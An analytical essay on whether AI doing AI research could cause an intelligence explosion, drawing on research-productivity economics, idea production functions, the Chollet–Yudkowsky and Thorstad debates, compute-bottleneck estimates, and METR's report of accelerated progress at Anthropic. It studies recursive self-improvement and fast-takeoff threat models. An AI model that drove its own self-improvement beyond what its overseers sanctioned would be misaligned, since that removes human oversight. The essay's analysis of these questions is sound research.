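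Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated these figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found a similar pattern in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. Their 2020 version keeps the figure for chips, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

### Growth per researcher

These economists define research productivity as proportional progress per unit of research effort:

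research productivity = percentage growth per year / number of researchers

Suppose ten researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year. If the same 2% later takes twenty researchers, research productivity has halved. Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a fixed percentage each year forever. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

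For most fields, they divide research spending by the average earnings of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure accounts for spending on equipment and gives less weight to weaker recruits, who earn less. For diseases, where spending is hard to separate, they count scientific publications or clinical trials instead.

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
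|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, counting only research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (it rose) |
| Cancer survival, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
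| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends a lot on which research is counted. For chips, other ways of adding up the industry's spending give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold, and counting Intel alone gives 347-fold. But productivity rises only for cotton, and only when the count includes research on pesticides and herbicides.

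The pattern is less regular in medicine, where ideas can get easier to find for a while before they get harder. Life expectancy in the United States has risen linearly rather than exponentially since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved. Cancer research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, when the US gained more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each clinical trial on cancer. By 2006 it gained just over one.

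Research productivity is falling across the whole US economy, not only within individual fields. Bloom and colleagues found that it halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. They based this on total factor productivity, which is the part of output that more workers and machines don't explain. Measuring the whole economy matters because new fields could have made up for declines in older ones, as people moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors.

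### Is steady percentage growth too much to ask?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the standard the paper sets. Doubling a chip's density in the 1970s meant adding a few thousand transistors, while doubling it today means adding billions, so it may not be surprising that it now takes more people.

Research productivity rose enormously in absolute terms. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies transistor density by about 3 million. If 18 times as many researchers achieved that, each was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors per year as a researcher in 1971. Productivity declined when measured as percentage growth per researcher, so the trend depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings.

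The economist Matt Clancy gives a simpler example in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, where a cook invents one recipe a year. The cook's recipe book grows by 10% a year when it has ten recipes but only 1% when it has a hundred, even though inventing a recipe hasn't become any harder.

He answers that the economic models already allow for this. In them, a given bundle of people and equipment produces a constant number of new ideas, but earlier ideas keep improving the equipment. Under fairly reasonable assumptions, the equipment improves just enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth. Declining research productivity means that the equipment didn't improve enough to do this.

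This makes the chip record directly relevant to self-improvement. The feedback loop that Tim Tyler described, in which computers help design chips, was already running. It helped, but it could not have sustained a doubling every two years without more people.

### Did other researchers find the same?

Clancy surveys several attempts to repeat the analysis. Boeing and Hünermund compared sales growth with research spending at German and Chinese companies. Research productivity fell about as fast in Germany as in the United States, and considerably faster in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that research productivity declined in manufacturing in all five rich countries they examined, but their results for information services were mixed. In Germany, for instance, productivity growth per researcher in that sector was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

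Machine learning fits the pattern, at least up to 2020. For a master's thesis, Besiroglu counted the people publishing papers in different areas of the field and compared their numbers with progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 for computer vision. The number of researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up. However, counting authors leaves out the growth of computing power, and benchmark scores have the same problem of scale as chess ratings.

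The main challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which measures ideas more directly by tracking the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and firms that patented more still became more productive to about the same degree as before. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

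An earlier version of the study, cited in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the data varied enough that the rise is uncertain. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, where a breakthrough is a patent whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article attributes the slowdown to markets, because less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones.

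This could explain much of the record for the whole economy, where an invention raises productivity only if firms adopt it. It is less convincing for chips, because transistor density is a physical property of the product and the leading manufacturers competed hard to increase it. Patents are also an uncertain measure of research output. If there are many more researchers and each now produces more patents, but the economy grows no faster, then the average patent must add less to growth than before, whatever the reason.

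### The idea production function

A single equation can describe all these cases. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the absolute progress made per year. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0.5, they make only 41% more. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, a fixed research team makes the same percentage gain each year. When β is 1, it makes the same absolute gain each year, like Clancy's cook, and when β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

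Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ/A^β. This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2. Technology then grows by 2% a year as long as research effort keeps growing at that rate. If research effort levels off, technology growth falls to 1% a year after 25 years and 0.67% after 50. Steady progress can therefore depend on growth in research effort that cannot continue forever.

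Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and calculate β from each record. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, their estimate of β is 3.4. Chips therefore show the mildest diminishing returns of any technology in the study whose research productivity clearly declined. Their research productivity still fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast and used up ideas at a corresponding pace.

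With β at 0.2, we estimate that if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have increased about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold. Its growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%.

When λ is 1, r (returns to research) is 1/β, which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy. The folded equation explodes only when r is above 1, a condition met by chips but not by the US economy.

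### Chollet's case that science already improves itself

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because scientists make better instruments, computers and mathematics and then use them to do more science. Yet he thinks scientific progress is roughly linear. Physicists arguably achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and mathematics isn't advancing much faster than it did in 1920.

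In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In science, researchers have to study longer before they reach the frontier, they specialise more narrowly, and larger groups find it harder to communicate. He concludes that better brains, or AI systems, would join a centuries-old loop of self-improvement without changing its character.

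In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says a graph of world output refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. He adds that people work around bottlenecks, which is why the economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He broadly agrees with Chollet that recent science hasn't accelerated, but he attributes this to human institutions and human brains. Brains can't hold everything known in a field and have to start from nothing in each generation, whereas an AI could copy what it knows.

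He also repeats that some feedback loops run far faster than others, so a loop inside a computer could behave very differently from the one that runs through civilisation.

Yudkowsky's most useful argument is a thought experiment that challenges Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that the next version of a software library would take just as long to appear. He guesses that progress might go 50 times as fast. By contrast, he thinks that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

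These are guesses, but anyone who accepts them concedes a lot to Chollet. If a thousandfold increase in thinking speed brings a fiftyfold increase in progress, then progress rises with speed to the power of 0.57. Thinking speed that rose in proportion to technology would then cause an explosion only if β were below 0.57. The chip estimate of β is below that, but the estimate for the whole economy is not.

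Yudkowsky gives another example of how poorly human effort combines. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. One game is weak evidence, but it illustrates why 18 times as many researchers might achieve much less than one researcher working 18 times as fast.

Chollet's evidence counts against the view that better tools alone bring acceleration. But it comes from a loop that improved the tools and not the researchers, so we can't infer much from it about how strong the effect of improving the researchers would be.

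### Thorstad and the fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) emphasizes the difficulty of the remaining problems more than the ability of the people solving them. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. Even a better angler would have to catch these harder fish. He cites drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

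He admits that part of the decline comes from the limits of human memory, and that AI systems would cope better with a large stock of knowledge. But he expects them to run out of easy discoveries too. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

He adds four other reasons for doubt:

- Claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence.
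- A single bottleneck can limit the whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast.
- Energy, money and the size of atoms limit hardware.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding.

The last of these again depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad would reply that someone has to show which scale matters for designing AI. He makes this point against Chalmers, who compares Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that smarter designers produce proportionally smarter systems. Thorstad answers that one comparison from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

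Thorstad's fishing argument has a more direct answer, which he partly supplies himself. He notes that Davidson and Roodman include falling research productivity in their models, and those models can still produce explosive growth. The outcome depends on whether effort rises faster than difficulty. Suppose λ is 1 and research effort grows in proportion to technology, so that both rise a thousandfold. With the chip value of β, research productivity falls only by a factor of 4, so growth becomes about 250 times faster, which counts against Thorstad's argument. With the value for the whole economy, research productivity falls by a factor of 16 billion and growth almost stops, which supports his argument.

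Physical limits and bottlenecks are harder to answer this way, because they would make β rise sharply at some point, but their existence doesn't establish where that point is. Thorstad is arguing against machines that surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice, and he accepts that falling research productivity may be no serious obstacle to a "hop, skip or jump" beyond what we know now. An explosion that ended well short of the level he argues against could still produce a fast takeoff.

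### Four explanations for the same record

Research effort multiplied while growth did not, and there could be several reasons for this. One is Thorstad's explanation that ideas get harder to find, which fits the decline in research productivity across fields as different as corn and computer chips.

A second possibility is that additional researchers duplicate one another's work, which means that λ is below 1. Duplication alone can't explain the chip record. If ideas had not become harder to find, 18 times as many researchers would have produced the same growth only if λ were zero, meaning that everyone hired after 1971 contributed nothing. But duplication could explain part of the fall in research productivity. With λ at 0.5, a 23-fold rise in effort across the US economy counts as only about a fivefold rise, and the 41-fold fall in productivity shrinks to about 9-fold. Bloom and colleagues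 note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that it may be lower when research expands suddenly than when it expands over decades.

Institutions may also waste the extra effort, as Yudkowsky believes modern science does. The patent studies describe a similar problem in markets. Companies may also spend more of their research budgets on protecting their position than on improving their products.

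Finally, the measures may miss much of the progress. Some crop research makes plants resistant to drought or pests, which raises yields only in bad years, and chip designers increasingly work on saving energy. Clancy accepts this but doubts it is enough to explain the pattern. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at higher yields would need to have fallen by 83% to 95%. For chips, the share aimed at packing in more transistors would need to have fallen from 100% to about 5%.

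All four could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

| Explanation | If researchers become faster | If they become more numerous | If they become more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Progress speeds up, then slows unless speed keeps rising | Progress speeds up, then slows unless numbers keep rising | Progress speeds up, and some ideas that were out of reach become available |
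| Researchers duplicate work | Progress speeds up nearly in proportion | Progress speeds up much less than in proportion | Progress speeds up, especially if they choose their projects better |
| Institutions dilute effort | Little changes while approvals and sales take as long as before | Little changes, and coordination may get worse | Much changes if they can work without the institutions |
| The measures miss progress | Progress speeds up more than past figures suggest | Progress speeds up more than past figures suggest | Progress speeds up, partly in ways the figures leave out |

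### One past, several futures

We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from a record of steady growth, because λ and β appear in the formula for the growth rate only as that ratio. Many pairs of values therefore fit the same history. For example, if research effort grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 2% a year whether λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6 or λ is 0.8 and β is 1.2.

Suppose the number of human researchers stops growing and AI makes research effort rise in proportion to technology. AI could do this by making each researcher faster or by adding researchers who work at the old speed. Making researchers faster avoids the duplication that comes with adding more of them, so doubling their speed doubles progress if experiments speed up as well, whereas doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ. Growth starts at 2% a year in every case, and the table shows the yearly rate once technology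 has improved tenfold.

| Values that fit the same past | Growth with faster researchers | Growth with more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| λ = 0.8, β = 1.2 | 1.3% | 0.8% |

In one of the four cases, growth keeps accelerating and technology becomes infinite after 125 years. In the other three, growth slows down. An economist with perfect data on the past could not tell which pair of values was correct, and would also need to know what kind of researchers AI would supply.

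How strongly better technology increases research effort matters just as much. If λ is 1 and the estimate for chips applies, each doubling of technology makes further growth about 15% harder, so effort only has to rise by more than 15% per doubling for growth to accelerate. With the estimate for the whole economy, effort would have to rise more than tenfold. Even Kremer's population loop, in which each doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, would fall short of that.

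## Does AI's share of AI research show the predicted feedback?

AI companies now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, so the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 is already partly running. If he is right, AI abilities should grow in a qualitatively different way as AI does more of the research.

### What r decides

In the idea production function, yearly progress in AI software quality, A, is L^λ A^(1−β), where L is research effort. The returns to research, r, are λ/β.

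Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. The folded equation gave the same three cases, and its exponent a equals r when λ is 1.

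Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 14.3 months when r is 0.8 (so β is 1.25) and 10.7 months when r is 1.2 (so β is 0.83).

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
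| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 3.2 months | 0.6 months | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. With r at 1.2, growth is superexponential, but the first few doublings look much like exponential growth, and the difference could be easy to miss with a noisy index.

The speed also depends on quantities other than r. If r is 1.2 but λ is 0.5, the ten doublings take 7.8 years instead of 6.3. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore treats r as one of four uncertain quantities. The others are how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, how quickly returns diminish when more researchers work in parallel, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits.

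### Estimates for AI software

Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill used historical data on AI progress and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. The paper concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models simple.

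*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts r at about 1. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper uses an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so software efficiency triples. The number of staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the two growth rates are about equal.

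This puts AI software exactly on the borderline, but only because of the estimate they chose. They list several others, and the table shows the value of r each would give if research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | The main training stage, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | The main training stage, largest models | 0.8 |
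| 3-fold | The main training stage | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 2.1 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total effort grew much faster than before, r is lower than these figures imply, unless progress sped up as well.

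The highest value is well below the value of about 5 for computer chips, and the lowest is slightly above the 0.3 for the US economy. So AI software may have better returns than the economy as a whole, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether they are high enough for an explosion.

### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

In the past, AI companies added researchers and computing power together. If AI took over the research, the amount of thinking could multiply while the number of chips stayed the same. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so progress might soon be limited by how many experiments they can run.

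Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, thinking and computing power are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research. Suppose both inputs matter equally at the start, and AI then makes thinking a thousand times as plentiful while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, total research effort rises 266-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, however much thinking AI adds.

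*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for a software-only explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If it is exactly 1, r has to clear a higher threshold, which would be 3 if thinking counted for a third of research effort. If it is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

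They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and employees are probably substitutes. The first version of their analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power would not block an explosion.

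The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading AI models. Because those models kept growing, each experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The paper's model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

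The opposite results come from the same 27 yearly observations. The data on research computing power are also very rough. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu think the second result is particularly vulnerable.

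Computing power could also limit progress even if experiments don't. Many improvements to training algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power used in training. If that computing power stopped growing, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without producing better models. However, companies may have found algorithms that help large models most because they were planning larger models, and they might find other kinds if they had a fixed number of chips.

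### How much of the work does AI do?

Most direct measurements come from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates.

In September 2026 it nonetheless found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

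Here are some other measurements, most of which Cunningham and colleagues collected:

| Measure | Result | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude's choice of research step beat a human researcher's | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
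| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used for coding assistants at OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers, in a survey published in May 2026 | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems |

None of this measures how much faster the companies discover better methods. More code helps only if it works and somebody can check it. Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

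*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models such bottlenecks by treating research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which AI can't yet do. Making AI more efficient lets it do more work on the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. A thousand more copies of a system that can't review code would therefore not reduce the reviewers' work.

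Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on more open-ended work, using research questions whose answers were not yet published. In both cases studied, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two cases are too few to show what agents can do in general, but they suggest that the agents were worse at judgement than at execution, as Byrnes expected.

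The writer Ramez Naam also sees a large gap between tests and real research. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on tasks from the company's own work. The measure is a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on these tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. His evidence also comes from a company, but this time the company's figures make its systems look less impressive than the benchmarks do.

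### Faster progress without feedback

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its estimate, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. This acceleration probably began too early for AI research assistants to have caused it, even though it looks like the predicted one. As late as February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. One influential study from that year found that AI slowed them down.

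Growth in ordinary inputs, without any help from AI, is also enough to explain a rate of about 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time the computing power used for training grows by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). This computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add 9 to 10.5 points. If software efficiency triples each year and has the same effect as more computing power, it adds another 7. The total of 16 to 18 points is slightly above the observed rate.

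This rough calculation doesn't explain why progress sped up in 2024, but it shows why the slope of the index alone can't reveal feedback. A company that spends more on chips and staff can improve its models faster even if AI does none of the research. Benjamin Todd made a similar point in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos seemed to be a sudden leap. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

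*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number much like Yudkowsky's k and finds that AI research could pass the threshold of 1 before any acceleration is visible. A steady trend is therefore only weak evidence that the feedback loop is safely below that threshold.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep progress speeding up, without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. To find out whether this is happening, they multiply three quantities:

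- r, the returns to research, which they put at 1
- the percentage increase in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch index
- the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e, which they put at 6.5

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each additional point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

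The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity then and quadrupled it in 2026, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Raising staff productivity also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs experiments too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If that is also their share of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The loop would then have to be five times as strong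 to sustain itself. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* gives a similar estimate, a shortfall of five to ten times.

All of these figures are averages over a period in which AI systems became much more useful to researchers. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each additional point is still rising. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining but seems to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that acceleration could become self-sustaining soon. The threshold in their calculation also depends on r, and falls from 15% per point to 8% if r is 1.9.

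### Anthropic's progress doubles

The most direct evidence of feedback appeared on 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR interviewed researchers and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

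METR based this mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

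METR's estimate is higher than those Anthropic had published. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company's report on Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later report on another model estimated about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes more of the unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

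Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the removals. He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

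Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

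If labour counts for a third of research effort, a 12-fold individual gain would speed up research overall by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3-fold, which is close to the twofold figure. Very large individual gains could therefore produce a much smaller overall acceleration, although this calculation doesn't confirm the employees' estimates.

METR's findings also allow a rough update of the test for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose Anthropic's models previously gained 10 points a year from computing power and 7 from better software, in line with the figures above. If total progress became 1.9 times as fast while computing power grew no faster, the contribution from software must have risen from 7 points a year to about 22. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it made software progress about 2.7 times as fast. Spread over the 16 or more points gained since February 2025, that speedup is at most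 about 6% per point.

The result is double the earlier 3% but well below 15%. It combines two different indexes and averages over 20 months, so the return on the newest models could be considerably higher. Still, doubling the speed of progress is not enough to show that the loop can sustain itself, especially since Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

### A spurt or a lasting acceleration?

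Feedback can also speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero makes the whole system only twice as efficient. Progress is fast while AI improves that process, then stalls. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

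These would be one-time gains. METR looked for signs that such limits would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found none. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the obstacles from the published report.

The acceleration could also continue but stay narrow. AI needs only the skills used to improve algorithms to keep the feedback loop going, so those skills could improve rapidly while others lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would also help reconcile METR's findings with Naam's, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at messier work at OpenAI.

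How far a narrow acceleration could go depends partly on what AI research requires. As the blogger Noah Smith explains in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where great persistence uncovers many easy results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were persistent, but the researchers still rejected their results. If progress depends on judging which results matter, AI's success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how well it will do AI research.

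The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated, but Smith reports their finding that each unit of progress has become more expensive. A company can then keep up its pace only if its budget grows. Better AI can also help with this by bringing in revenue to pay for more chips and data. This resembles Kremer's loop, with chips in place of people, and it could keep progress accelerating even if software feedback alone were too weak. It is slower than software feedback, though, because people have to sell the services and build the data centres. So far, AI companies have funded most of their spending with outside investment, so the growth in computing power reflects what investors expect from future systems more than what present systems earn.
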